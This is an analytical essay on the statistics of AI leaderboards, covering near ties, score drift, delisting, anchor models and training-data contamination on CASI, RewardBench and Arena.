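The gap between two models' scores has a larger standard error than either score alone, because both scores vary. If each model is tested on its own sample of items, the standard error of the gap is √(SE₁² + SE₂²), or about 1.4 times that of one score when the two standard errors are equal. A lead smaller than 1.96 times the standard error of the gap is a near tie, because two equally good models would be at least that far apart by chance more than 5% of the time.

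A small lead can be due to chance even on a fixed test. A reward model normally gives the same reply the same score every time, so QRM-Gemma-2-27B will beat INF-ORM on RewardBench 2 however often anyone repeats the test. But that result only covers the test's 1,865 items, and a small lead may not carry over to the other requests developers use reward models on. The same problem affects users of chat models because, as MIT News points out, someone who picks a top-ranked model probably expects it to do better on their own, similar tasks too.

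### A lead of three prompts

Claude Haiku 4.5 took first place on CASI in November 2025 with 95.89, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came second with 95.86. If we treat these scores as pass rates on 10,000 prompts, which is a rough approximation, the standard error is 0.20 points for each score and 0.28 for the gap between them. A lead of less than 0.55, about two standard errors, is therefore a near tie. Haiku 4.5 led by 0.03, or three prompts. If F5 Labs had repeated the test with 10,000 fresh prompts of the same kind, Sonnet 4.5 would have had about a 47% chance of coming out ahead.

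This calculation assumes that the two models' results are independent. If both models were tested on the same prompts, as seems likely, a paired comparison is more precise. Some prompts are hard for nearly every model and others are easy for almost all of them, and comparing the models prompt by prompt removes the effect of this shared difficulty. Only the prompts on which the models' results differ affect the gap, and its standard error is about √(b + c)/n, where b is the number of prompts that only the first model passes, c is the number that only the second passes, and n is the total number of prompts.

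On the pass-rate assumption, Haiku 4.5 failed 411 prompts and Sonnet 4.5 failed 414. If 300 of those failures were on the same prompts, Sonnet alone would have failed 114 and Haiku alone 111, and the error of the gap would fall from 0.28 points to 0.15. With 400 shared failures it would be 0.05, still larger than the lead. In the most favourable case for Haiku, Sonnet failed every prompt Haiku failed and three more. Even that wouldn't settle which model was better, because three coin tosses all land the same way up a quarter of the time.

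CASI is a weighted score, not a pass rate, so the error is probably larger than 0.20. If a tenth of the prompts carried half the weight, for example, it would be about 0.33. The prompts are also related. According to the notes in the F5 Labs archive, software agents proposed a shortlist of 20 new vulnerabilities and then wrote all 10,000 prompts for August 2025. A model that fails one prompt is more likely to fail others that use the same method, so 10,000 related prompts give less information than 10,000 unrelated ones.

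Later editions give some idea of the true variation. Six editions between November 2025 and May 2026 include scores for both Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5. Haiku was ahead in November, March and May, and Sonnet was ahead in December, January and April. The gap ranged from 0.45 points in Haiku's favour to 2.01 in Sonnet's, with a standard deviation of 0.88, more than three times what the simple formula predicts. Some of this variation comes from changes in the mix of attacks rather than luck, but both matter to a buyer who wants to know which model will better resist next month's attacks.

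### Small sections, large errors

RewardBench 2 has far fewer items than CASI, and its leaders score lower, so its error is larger. For a score of 76.5 on 1,865 items, the simple formula gives an error of about 1.0 point. Weighting the six sections equally raises it to about 1.1. The three smallest sections (instruction following, maths and ties) contain 24% of the items but account for about 85% of the variance in INF-ORM's score.

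QRM-Gemma-2-27B's 0.2-point lead over INF-ORM and Claude Opus 4 is a near tie. It is well within the error of the gap, which is about 1.6 points before accounting for the models being tested on the same items. Gemini 2.5 Flash's earlier half-point lead over QRM-Gemma was also a near tie. In the current version of the table from Malik and colleagues, the eight models in eighth through fifteenth place span only 1.4 points. Eight equally good models, each tested on its own sample of items, would typically span about three points.

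Skywork's 2025 model is harder to judge. It leads LMUnit-qwen2.5-72b by 2.0 points. Without pairing, the error of that gap is about 1.5, so a lead of less than 3.0, twice that error, is a near tie. Pairing takes into account the correlation ρ between the scores of two models on the same test, which makes the error of the gap √(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2ρSE₁SE₂). If ρ were about 0.55 or more, Skywork's lead would be clear. Calculating ρ requires both models' results on each item, which a table of averages doesn't contain.

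### Ranks given as ranges

Leaderboards can report this uncertainty. Arena gives each model a raw rank, based on its score alone, and a "rank spread", which runs from the best to the worst rank it could plausibly have. To find the best rank, Arena counts the other models whose lowest plausible score is above this model's highest, then adds one. To find the worst, it counts the other models whose highest plausible score is above this model's lowest, then adds one.

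In a late 2026 copy of Arena's text ranking, two Google models scored 1526 ± 10 and 1522 ± 5, and a Meta model scored 1511 ± 6. Given the margins of error, any of the three could rank first. The fourth model, from Anthropic, scored 1507 ± 6 and could rank anywhere from third to tenth.

The leader's margin of error is twice as wide as that of the second-place model because it had only 4,273 votes, compared with 20,779. This problem is common with new leaders, because a model that has just entered the leaderboard has had little time to collect votes, so its place at the top is least certain when it is first reported.

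Checking whether ranges overlap is a cautious test that can make models look tied when they aren't. The Google leader is 15 points ahead of the Meta model. If the errors are independent, the margin for that gap is √(10² + 6²), or 11.7 points, so the lead is clear even though the two ranges overlap. The 4-point gap between the Google models is well within its margin of 11.2. Comparing the models directly therefore gives two joint leaders, while the rank spreads allow three.

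Arena also says that two models are tied if their rank spreads overlap. Taken literally, this rule would tie the first model with the fourth, because both could be third, even though their score ranges don't overlap. Checking whether a model's rank spread includes first place is more useful for judging a claim to the top spot.

Some pages on the site omit the ranges. On 22 November 2026 the overview from Arena (2026) listed Gemini 4 Carbon first with 1,527, "7 points above rank 2", and gave no margin of error. Even if that gap were exact, a 7-point lead on the Elo scale means that voters would prefer the leader's answer to the second-ranked model's only about 51% of the time.

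Two entries of the same model can also get different scores, which critics of Arena presented as a flaw. LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that such scores stay within a reasonable confidence interval and that the critics had left the intervals out. If the reply is right, that is a good reason to print the intervals beside every rank, since a gap of that size can appear even when the models are identical.

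Another option is to name a leading group. When Arena introduced its Alignment Index, it described GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 as among the highest-scoring models, without naming a winner.

### When a few votes decide first place

Another way to test a lead is to check how little of the data would have to change for another model to come first. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, found that removing 0.003% of the votes could be enough.

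Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, extended the test in May 2026 to seven sets of paired comparisons, including basketball and tennis results. They estimated how much each comparison contributed to the gap at the top, then changed the most influential ones until a different name came first. They stopped if that took more than 5% of the data. The results for the five sets that rank AI models were:

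| Data | Comparisons | Reversals needed | Removals needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 57,477 | 3 | 5 |
| Chatbot Arena, AI judges | 49,938 | 6 | 9 |
| Vision Arena | 29,849 | 25 | 50 |
| WebDev Arena | 10,501 | 12 | 179 |
| MT-Bench, human votes | 3,355 | 46 | 92 |

In four of the five leaderboards, reversing fewer than 1% of the comparisons changed the leader. MT-Bench has the fewest comparisons but needed the most reversals, presumably because its leader was further ahead. Many votes therefore don't guarantee a secure first place if the top two models are almost level.

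These are worst-case figures, because the researchers chose which comparisons to change based on their effect on the ranking. Changing comparisons at random barely altered the overall order. In a stricter test at one chosen position in each ranking, the lower model had to move far enough ahead that the two models' ranges didn't overlap. That took 13 times as many changes on average. The study is good evidence that some first places are near ties, but it doesn't show how likely an ordinary new batch of votes is to change them.

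### What happens to the top 1%

A second study from May 2026, *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues), looked at noise across a whole leaderboard. It analysed more than 4,000 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which averaged scores from six capability tests. Its statistical method treated each answer as depending on the AI model's general ability, its skill specific to that test, and the question's difficulty. The method also allowed for each AI model's size, training method and submitter. The study then re-ranked the AI models by their estimated general ability.

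Only one of the roughly 40 models in the original top 1% was still there afterwards. About 90% stayed in the top tenth, though the paper's wording is unclear on whether this means 90% of the original top 1% or of the original top tenth. Of the bottom 1%, 64% stayed in that group. Across the whole leaderboard, roughly one pair of models in six changed order between the two rankings.

The top may be less stable because it is more crowded. Many entries were modified copies of a few base models, so a small change in score could move one past dozens of near-duplicates. But chance is only part of the explanation, because the new ranking also measures something different. A model that ranked near the top because it was unusually good at following instructions would lose that advantage in a ranking of general ability. The result shows that the exact order at the top depends heavily on how researchers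 combine the scores, but it doesn't mean that luck put 39 of those 40 models there.

Neither study tested a safety leaderboard, so their percentages don't apply directly to CASI or RewardBench 2. The studies do suggest that "in the top tenth" is a much more reliable claim than "first".

### A near tie is still a good result

A developer whose model wins by 0.03 points can fairly argue that a near tie shows both models are good. In November 2025, the top three models on CASI, all Claude models, were within 0.56 points of each other, and the fourth was almost ten points behind. Chance could easily have changed the order of the top three, but it is very unlikely to explain the gap between them and the fourth.

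When two models nearly tie, buyers can choose between them on other grounds. Haiku 4.5 cost about a third as much as Sonnet 4.5 on F5 Labs' measure of cost relative to security, while Sonnet averaged 49.6% on the capability tests and Haiku 41.7%. Those differences matter more to most buyers than a security gap of three prompts in 10,000. With a gap that small, the models in first and second place can both claim to be among the best on that test.

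### How many changes of leader survive

The table below gives the same calculation for all seven recorded changes of leader on CASI. Its last column shows how many failures the top two models would need to share for a paired comparison to make the lead clear.

| Edition | New leader | Lead over second place | Lead needed without pairing | Shared failures needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.85 | 0.65 | Already clear |
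| November 2025 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.03 | 0.55 | Never clear |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.93 | 0.45 | Already clear |
| March 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.03 | 0.48 | Never clear |
| April 2026 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.29 | 0.37 | About 75 of Haiku's 170 |
| July 2026 | Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.54 | 0.72 | About 340 of Sonnet's 692 |
| August 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 0.39 | 0.41 | About 20 of Fable's 199 |

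Two of the seven new leaders were clearly ahead without pairing, and pairing could have raised that number to as many as five. Of the doubtful leads, the August one is the most likely to be real, although F5 Labs itself called it "thinner than it looks". If the gap between two models typically varies as much as it did between Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, the June 2025 lead is barely clear and the others are not.

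A new leader can be clearly ahead of the old one but almost tied with a third model. In March 2026, Sonnet 4.6 was 1.46 points ahead of Opus 4.5, the leader in January, but almost tied with Haiku 4.5. If a leader kept first place until a rival beat it by more than the unpaired margin, CASI would have had five changes of leader instead of seven, and the average reign would have been 16 weeks instead of 11. Sonnet 4 would have narrowly kept first place in November 2025, when its rival's lead was less than 0.01 points short of that margin. Haiku 4.5 would have taken first place from Sonnet 4.6 a month later than in the published tables, in May 2026, when it led by 1.33 points.

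The first RewardBench's former leaders were also scored on the fresh items in RewardBench 2, which helps show which changes of leader were more than chance. The gaps from Starling to ArmoRM and from ArmoRM to Skywork's 2024 model are far too large to be chance. Nemotron led between ArmoRM and Skywork but has no RewardBench 2 score, so one or both of the changes between those two could be more than chance. INF-ORM's 0.7-point lead over Skywork is a near tie. By this check, two or three of the four recorded changes were more than chance.

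RewardBench 2 probably had three changes of leader. QRM-Gemma seems to have replaced Gemini in first place without outscoring it. LMUnit's 5.4-point lead over QRM-Gemma is clear, and Skywork's 2.0-point lead over LMUnit could be clear in a paired comparison. Across all three leaderboards, between five and ten of the 14 changes are clear, or slightly fewer if CASI varies as much as the Haiku and Sonnet scores suggest.

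Chance can't explain the most recent change of leader on CASI. In late November 2026, F5 Labs ranked Claude Sonnet 5 first with 98.00, 3.39 points ahead of Claude Haiku 5.5. A lead of about 0.5 points would have been enough to rule out chance. By 4 December, Haiku 5.5 was first, though its score had risen by only 0.29 points, to 94.90, so Sonnet 5 had either lost more than three points within days or was no longer listed.

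## When the test or the list changes and the model does not

Claude Haiku 5.5 replaced Claude Sonnet 5 at the top of CASI between late November and 4 December 2026, although Haiku's score had barely risen. One possible explanation is drift, a change in scores that comes from the test or its conditions while the model stays the same. Another is delisting, in which organisers remove an entry that no other entry has beaten. Either can change which model ranks first without any model getting better or worse.

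Open-weight models are the best ones to check for drift because their published parameters don't change. If a score changes, the cause must be how someone ran or tested the model.

### Fixed models with moving scores

Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen3.5-397B-A17B scored 92.37 on CASI in May 2026, 77.58 in June, 81.13 in July and 93.18 in August. It ranked fifth or sixth in all four tables from F5 Labs, so a reader who followed only the ranks would have seen almost no change. Microsoft's Phi-4, also open-weight, fell from 94.25 in February 2025 to 76.20 in December, and from second place to tenth. Nearly half of the drop in score came in the first month.

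The largest drops in the published tables came between the February and March 2025 editions. GPT-3.5 Turbo fell from 72.76 to 18.73. OpenAI could in principle have altered that model, which is closed, but two open-weight models also fell, Llama 3.3 70B by 19 points and DeepSeek-R1 by 21. Eight models that had been within 2.3 points of one another in February were spread over 53 points in March. F5 Labs doesn't explain the change in its archive.

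CASI's scoring method may be part of the reason. F5's *Introducing the CASI Leaderboard* (2025) describes a composite score that factors in a model's "Defensive Breaking Point", meaning the easiest attack that succeeds and the least computing power it needs. A single new, easy attack can therefore lower a model's score by many points, even if the model resists all the older prompts as well as before.

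Points lost are also a poor guide to which models the new test affected most. In June 2026 F5 Labs wrote that the scores of Anthropic's models had fallen slightly, while the Qwen3.5 family had the steepest decline. That is true in points, but a model that scores 98 starts with very few failures, and comparing each model's shortfall from 100 gives a different result.

| Model | May 2026 | June 2026 | Points lost | Growth in shortfall from 100 |
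|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.32 | 93.63 | 4.69 | 3.8 times |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.99 | 91.26 | 5.73 | 2.9 times |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 92.37 | 77.58 | 14.79 | 2.9 times |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 91.49 | 74.73 | 16.76 | 3.0 times |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 91.03 | 73.31 | 17.72 | 3.0 times |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 88.06 | 77.09 | 10.97 | 1.9 times |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 87.11 | 82.93 | 4.18 | 1.3 times |

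The shortfalls of four models from three developers grew by almost the same factor. A harder test would produce that pattern, and it is hard to see how three developers could have produced it by changing their models. Haiku 4.5 kept first place, although its shortfall grew by the largest factor of all seven models. These factors are only rough because CASI isn't a simple failure rate. The harder test also changed the order. GPT-5.4 Mini rose from tenth place to fourth even though it lost four points.

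In August, by contrast, all six models that also appear in the July table gained between 4.5 and 15.6 points. The top score rose from 93.08, for Sonnet 5, to 98.01, for Fable 5. Sonnet 5 itself scored 97.62 in August, so about 92% of that rise would have happened without Fable 5 and is not evidence that the best available security improved.

Averages across a whole leaderboard are harder to interpret, because the list of models changes too. F5 Labs reported that CASI scores fell by 12.5% on average in August 2025, after it switched to 10,000 prompts written entirely by software agents. The eight models in both the July and August top tens fell by only 4.5%. Models further down may well have lost more. But F5 Labs also tested several new models that month that scored poorly, including Grok 4, which scored 3.32, and three Mistral models that averaged 13.36. If the average included them, they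 would have lowered it even if the test had not changed.

Two months earlier, changes to the list had probably raised the average. F5 Labs reported a rise of about 7% in June 2025 and took it as a hopeful sign that developers were paying more attention to security, but the seven models that stayed in the top ten had slipped very slightly. In July, F5 Labs said the release of Sonnet 4 had skewed the June scores and kept them from dropping.

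### Hosting, settings and the judge

A model with fixed parameters can still behave differently depending on who runs it. A hosting company may compress the parameters to save memory, or add its own filter. Arena treats the host as part of an entry's identity. In September 2025 it listed versions of the image model Seedream 4 separately when they ran on an outside platform, and in August 2026 it replaced the scores of two other image models after moving them to their native service. F5 Labs' first table named a source for each model, such as Azure for Phi-4 and Hugging Face for Llama 3.3. The next edition dropped that column, so outsiders can't check whether Phi-4 ran in the same place all year.

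A model's settings could affect its score as much as its hosting does. GPT-5.5's CASI score rose by 13 points between June and July 2026, while the scores of the other five models in both tables changed by less than four. F5 Labs' capability figure for GPT-5.5 also rose, by 12 points, while its figures for the other five fell. A higher effort setting would explain both rises, but F5 Labs doesn't mention one.

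Sonnet 5's settings may also have changed. Its capability figure fell from 53.4% in July to 41.7% in August, while no other model's figure moved by more than 1.7 points. But the August rise in CASI scores doesn't depend on Sonnet 5, because Haiku 4.5 gained 4.86 points while its capability figure stayed the same.

With closed models, the developer may also change the system itself. In its May 2026 commentary, F5 Labs compared six Claude releases that have dates in their names with models that developers update under an unchanged name. None of the six had varied by more than 2.5 points in three or four months, while the original GPT-5 had varied by 29.9 points and a preview of Gemini 3 Pro by 55.7. F5 Labs recommends giving more weight to a high score from a dated release with a long record. This is sensible, but a steady record also depends on the test. Haiku 4.5 had by then varied by 1.62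 points over four months, and it lost almost three times as much in the next edition.

A new release under a familiar brand needs its own test. *The Moving Target* (2026) followed four lines of open chat models through successive releases, using tests of truthfulness, fairness and safety. The top-scoring line changed in nine of ten cases, compared with about three quarters if the order had been reshuffled at random each time. A line's old rank was therefore almost no help in predicting its new one. The study covers only models of up to 12 billion parameters.

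The last possible cause of a ranking change is the judge that marks the replies. Many tests use a language model for this, and *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of testing failures, points out that such a judge's verdicts vary with the prompt, the marking criteria, the language and the settings. Agreement between two of these judges is only weak evidence that their marks are right, since both may prefer fluent answers to accurate ones.

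*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) introduces a way to tell whether the judge or the product has changed. At regular intervals, the current judge re-marks one item from a fixed set that people have already marked. Changes to the product can't affect these items, so if the gap between the judge's marks and the human marks shifts, the judge must have changed.

Someone who checks for a shift after every item will eventually see one by chance. An ordinary significance test repeated this way raised false alarms in 75% of the runs in which nothing had changed. Li instead keeps a running total that starts at 1 and grows as evidence of a change builds up. If the judge hasn't changed, the chance that this total ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however often anyone checks.

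In trials, the method identified the judge as the cause in all 60 runs in which Li swapped one Gemini model for another as the judge. It was right in 110 of 120 runs after a switch to stricter marking instructions had distorted the main results. The whole system cost about 64% as much as having the expensive judge mark everything, because a cheaper judge did most of the marking. But when the alarms for the judge and the product go off close together, the method attributes the change to the judge, so it can miss a real decline in the product that happens at the same time.

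### Leaders that leave the list

Haiku 4.5 rose from third to first on ARS, F5 Labs' ranking for agents, between March and April 2026, while its score stayed at 94.57. In March it was behind Opus 4.5 (98.05) and Sonnet 4.5 (95.01). By April, F5 Labs had started listing only the newest model in each Claude line, so Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 replaced those two models, and both scored lower than Haiku 4.5.

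Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 returned to the table in August with scores of 88.71 and 88.62, below Haiku 4.5's 90.61. Haiku may have been more resistant than both all along, but the April table is not evidence of that, because Haiku rose by keeping an old score while F5 Labs removed the two models above it.

July's leader, Sonnet 5, is missing from August's ARS table, probably for a similar reason. The table has no Claude model newer than the 4.5 generation, although the CASI table of the same date has three. F5 Labs more likely left the newer models out than found that all their scores had collapsed. If so, delisting accounts for two of the five changes of leader on ARS.

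CASI is less affected. At each of its seven recorded changes of leader up to August 2026, the old leader was still in the table with a lower score. An unlisted model can still outscore the official leader, as Sonnet 4.5 did in April 2026 with 98.43 to Haiku 4.5's 98.30, though that gap is too small to show which model was better.

By late November, eight of the ten models in F5 Labs' August table were gone, including Fable 5, which had led with 98.01. Its successor, Fable 5.1, was seventh. Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 were still listed alongside their successors, so F5 Labs had not limited the table to the newest models. The tenth-place model scored 89.15, so either Fable 5 had lost almost nine points since August or F5 Labs had stopped listing it.

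When a model disappears from the F5 Labs leaderboard, readers can't tell whether it fell below tenth place or F5 Labs removed it, because F5 Labs has published only the top ten since April 2025 and keeps the remaining results for a commercial product. Organisers have good reasons to prune a list, since old models go out of use and near-identical versions crowd out other entries. They could do so without hiding anything if they kept retired models in a separate table with their last score, its date and the reason for removal.

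### Renewing a test or keeping it

Organisers could prevent one cause of drift by never changing the test, but eventually the best models would all score about the same. The test would then be saturated, meaning it could no longer rank them.

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured how common this is. For each of 60 text-based tests, they compared the best score, s₁, with the fifth best, s₅, and calculated a saturation index:

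S = exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅)/SE

SE is the standard error of the gap. The index is near 1 when the top five are too close to separate and near 0 when the gap is clear. Of the 60 tests, 29 scored at least 0.7, which the researchers class as high, and 14 of those scored at least 0.9.

That count depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues calculate the error. They use the square root of the number of questions so that a few enormous tests don't dominate, which means a test with 10,000 questions is treated as if it had 100. If the best model gets 90% on such a test and the fifth gets 88%, the index is about 0.8, which counts as high saturation. With all 10,000 questions counted, it would be almost zero. When they tried the full number, fewer than one test in five stayed in the same category, although the tests' ranking by saturation barely changed. Their comparisons between kinds of test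 are therefore more reliable than their finding that nearly half are saturated.

Age and size were the most consistent predictors of saturation. Among tests less than two years old, 43% were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, though this difference alone isn't statistically significant. Larger tests and tests written by experts were less likely to be saturated. Keeping the questions secret made no visible difference, but only four of the 60 tests were private, which is too few to conclude that secrecy doesn't help.

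When a test stays the same, developers can also learn which attacks to defend against. In July 2025 F5 Labs noted that a well-publicised attack from early 2024 had become steadily less effective, while two of its own methods still worked much more often. It suspected that developers were blocking particular attacks without fixing the underlying weaknesses. F5 Labs sells security testing, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but one would expect this pattern if developers prepare for known tests.

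Renewing a test can restore its ability to separate models, as RewardBench 2 did for reward models. On CASI, the gap between first and fifth place grew from 6.0 points in May 2026 to 16.1 in June, but the renewal also meant that June scores couldn't be compared directly with May scores. By August, the gap had shrunk to 3.4 points.

Even a small update to a test can change scores. *The Wording Effect* (2026) reworded test questions without changing their meaning and found that some scores rose and others fell. Language models checked the rewording and marked the answers, with no human check, so some of the change may come from inconsistent marking. Organisers who want to measure the effect on their own test have to pay for more than a standard run.

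### Anchor models and shared questions

Organisers can update a test and still measure how its difficulty changes if they rerun a few anchor models in every edition. An anchor is a fixed model version, ideally open-weight, that the organisers run on the same hardware with the same settings each time. If every anchor's score falls, the test has become harder.

The best evidence that judgments of a model can change when the model does not comes from human voters. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 1.26 million blind votes on Chatbot Arena (now Arena) from May 2023 to August 2024, using only pairs of models that had not changed. For the same pair, the share of voters who chose "both are bad" rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The share also rose among repeat voters, so newcomers with higher standards can't be the whole explanation.

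The researchers then estimated each month's harshness from votes on other models and subtracted it from each model's results. This cut the average rise from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. Voters' choices between two answers were much steadier. In 2024 the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend. A ranking based on direct comparisons is therefore less exposed to this kind of drift than one based on pass marks.

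The three Qwen3.5 models in the table above, which serve as anchors, lost an average of 14.5 CASI points in June 2026. Adding that back to Haiku 4.5's score would give 108, which is above the maximum of 100. The anchors' shortfalls from 100 grew by an average factor of 2.6, and dividing Haiku's shortfall by that factor gives a more believable 97.6, close to its May score of 98.32. But the three factors ranged from 1.9 to 3.0, so the correction is too rough to settle a lead of half a point.

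A good set of anchors would include both strong and weak models, because a model that already fails almost everything has little room to score lower on a harder test. The organisers would also have to replace anchors as the field improves, with some overlap between old and new. On a test of CASI's size, each anchor adds about 10,000 replies to generate and mark per edition. Closed models make poor anchors because their developers can update or withdraw them.

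A leaderboard could also carry some prompts over from one edition to the next. If CASI kept 1,000 prompts from its previous set, a model that passed 80% of them would have a standard error of 1.3 points on those prompts, compared with 0.4 on a full set of 10,000. That would be precise enough to detect June's drift but not to confirm a typical change of leader. Developers would also have longer to learn the prompts that stay.

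When the leader changes at the same time as the test, one extra run may be enough to tell whether the new lead depends on the new test. F5 Labs already had Sonnet 5's result on the July 2026 prompts, so it could have tested Fable 5 on them too. If Fable 5 had also beaten Sonnet 5 on those, its first place would not have depended on the new prompts.

Organisers can also keep the old version open alongside the new one and publish two tables. Scores within each table stay comparable, but the organisers have to test every new model on both versions, and scores on the old one keep bunching near the maximum. Freezing the old version takes less work, though researchers may keep citing its last leader for years, as they have with the first RewardBench.

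### Public change logs

Readers can use a change log to see when a leaderboard may have drifted, although the log doesn't prevent drift. Arena publishes one with dated entries for new models, renamed models and changes to its methods. It has also released its full leaderboard history as a public dataset, so researchers can look up the tables from before and after a change.

Some of the logged changes altered what a score means. Until 30 September 2026, Arena's measure of how well an agent takes correction was based only on whether the agent fixed a mistake right after the user pointed it out. An agent that made more mistakes had more chances to earn credit. The new version counts every turn that Arena can judge, so getting things right the first time also helps. On 12 October, Arena redefined its measure of how reliably agents use the command line and reported that many models had shifted.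 The old version had ignored sessions without any errors. Because of both changes, new scores can't be compared with earlier ones, but the old measures had rewarded the wrong thing.

Arena can make old and new scores largely comparable, because it keeps records of votes and sessions and can rescore them under the new rules. In both cases it promised to publish recalculated scores. F5 Labs would find this harder when it changes its prompts, since it would have to run the old models again. But recalculation can also change the record of which models ranked first in the past, as happened with Epoch AI's index.

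The log also records changes in which votes count towards a score and how. On 12 May 2026, Arena began counting votes from the 10% of ordinary chats that it had turned into contests between two models. These involved longer and harder requests. Arena found that voters favoured the answer on the left, and that a model had an advantage if its developer had also made the model used earlier in the chat, so it corrected for both. In July, after Fable 5 returned from its suspension, Arena discarded the model's votes from before 1 July on four leaderboards.

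Even a log with daily entries can't always separate one cause from another. On 30 September, Arena both added Gemini 4 Argon to its agent leaderboard and changed the correction measure. Anyone comparing the tables before and after that date needs the recalculated scores to tell how much of a shift came from the new model and how much from the changed measure.

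## How entries are prepared and submitted

Developers choose what data to train a model on, which version to enter on a leaderboard and, on some leaderboards, whether to make the result public. These choices can raise a model's ranking without making it safer to use. How much they matter depends partly on who runs the test and who can check it.

### From developer to table row

Ai2 tested reward models itself for the first RewardBench, but it also listed scores that developers had measured. According to the benchmark's notes, an asterisk after a model's name, as with SFR-LLaMa-3.1-70B-Judge, means that the score came from outside Ai2 and that Ai2 had not verified it.

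Outsiders can check a developer's reported score if the model's parameters are public. In *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead* (July 2025), Zhilin Wang reran Skywork's experimental 40M model on JudgeBench, which tests whether a judge can pick the correct answer from two. Wang got 82%, while Skywork had reported 83.4%. Skywork had weighted the test's four subject areas equally, whereas the official method weights every item equally.

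Arena evaluates public and unreleased models differently. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, the site collects at least 1,000 votes on a public model and then lists it, and nobody can pause or end the process once it has begun. An unreleased model runs under a code name, and its developer may withdraw it early. Arena sends the result privately to the developer and then removes the model from the site.

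| Entry | Who measures the score | Who can see it before listing | Can the developer stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, with asterisk | The developer | The developer | Yes, by not submitting it |
| RewardBench, without asterisk | Ai2 | Ai2, and a developer who runs the public test first | Only by keeping the model private |
| Arena, public model | Arena, from users' votes | Arena | No |
| Arena, unreleased model | Arena, from users' votes | Arena and the developer | Yes |

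### Test prompts in shared training data

Contamination means that test questions, or close copies of them, are in a model's training data. The best-documented case on RewardBench involved 80,000 preference pairs that Skywork published in 2024, which several other top models also used. Nathan Lambert, first author of the RewardBench paper, described it in a note titled *MagPie RewardBench Contamination (found through SkyWorks Preferences)*.

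Lambert judged the overlap unintentional. Part of Skywork's data came from Magpie, a method that gives a chat model a template with the user's request left blank, so that the model invents one. Lambert's best guess was that Meta had trained the model used, Llama 3.1 405B, on some of the same prompts that RewardBench uses, and that the model reproduced them when inventing requests. Some of the overlap may also have come from RewardBench itself, which had taken a few prompts from a collection that drew on popular training sets.

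Lambert searched for runs of at least seven words that appeared in both a RewardBench prompt and a Skywork prompt, and found 673 matches.

| Part of RewardBench | Matches | Prompts in that part |
|---|---|---|
| Maths | 233 | 447 |
| Code in six languages | 297 | 984 |
| Refusals of dangerous requests | 32 | 100 |
| Refusals of offensive requests | 31 | 100 |
| Other safety prompts | 2 | 540 |
| Chat, easy and hard | 78 | 814 |
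| Total | 673 | 2,985 |

Lambert's program searched six portions of Skywork's data one at a time and recorded the best match in each, so it could count the same RewardBench prompt up to six times. The 673 matches therefore don't show that 23% of the test had leaked. If the published counts came straight from that program, those matches could represent as few as 120 different prompts, and the matches for dangerous requests would represent between 6 and 32.

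Seven shared words can also be a coincidence. Liu and colleagues later ran a stricter search on new data, requiring 13 words in a row, and about 23% of the matches were still false alarms. Lambert's program compared only the prompts. The training data included some of the test's prompts, but not necessarily the replies that a reward model would have to choose between.

Skywork's next release suggests that the overlap didn't raise RewardBench scores much. The company removed the matching pairs and retrained both of its models, and each score rose by about half a point. If the models had ranked high because their training data included test prompts, both scores should have fallen. On RM-Bench, which takes prompts from some of the same older tests, the smaller model dropped from 71.8 to 64.7, but the larger one lost less than a point. Each model was retrained only once, so some of these changes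 may be due to chance.

Lambert published the overlapping prompts and a cleaned version of the dataset, and Ai2 added a warning flag to the models known to have trained on the original. Ai2 had already given RewardBench's older test sets half weight because developers could train on public data made for the same tests.

Wang pointed out that Ai2 could apply the flag only to models whose training data it knew, so a developer could avoid the flag by keeping that data private.

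### A test for memorised formatting

Skywork had not released the data behind its 2025 reward models when Wang wrote about them that July, so nobody could repeat Lambert's search. Wang was suspicious because the 40M model had beaten every earlier model on seven tests, even though scores on some of those tests were almost unrelated.

Wang looked for indirect evidence in JudgeBench's 154 general-knowledge items. Each item ends with an instruction to write the letter of the chosen answer five times, as in "KKKKK". The repetition helps a program find the answer but doesn't affect which reply is correct. Wang deleted the instruction and the repeated letters in the replies, then scored five Skywork models again. The replies still gave the answer letter elsewhere, so a model that was judging the answers themselves should have kept its score.

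| Skywork model (8 billion parameters) | Original items | Instruction removed | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, Llama, experimental 40M | 80.5 | 66.9 | 13.6 |
| 2025, Llama, ordinary | 74.7 | 70.1 | 4.6 |
| 2025, Qwen3 | 69.5 | 63.6 | 5.9 |
| 2024, Llama, original | 58.5 | 53.0 | 5.5 |
| 2024, Llama, retrained | 59.7 | 53.9 | 5.8 |

The 40M model went from almost six points ahead of the ordinary version to three points behind it. Wang concluded that the 40M model was fitted much more closely to the format of these items than the other models were.

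The evidence is suggestive but weak. The 40M model lost 21 items and the ordinary version lost seven, a difference of 14. If every changed verdict was a loss, that is about 2.6 standard errors, which chance would rarely produce. If some verdicts improved, the standard error is larger, and with more than about 50 changed verdicts across the two models, the difference could be chance. A model could also have learned the format from other data without having seen the test items. Wang called the design imperfect and described contamination as possible, not proven.

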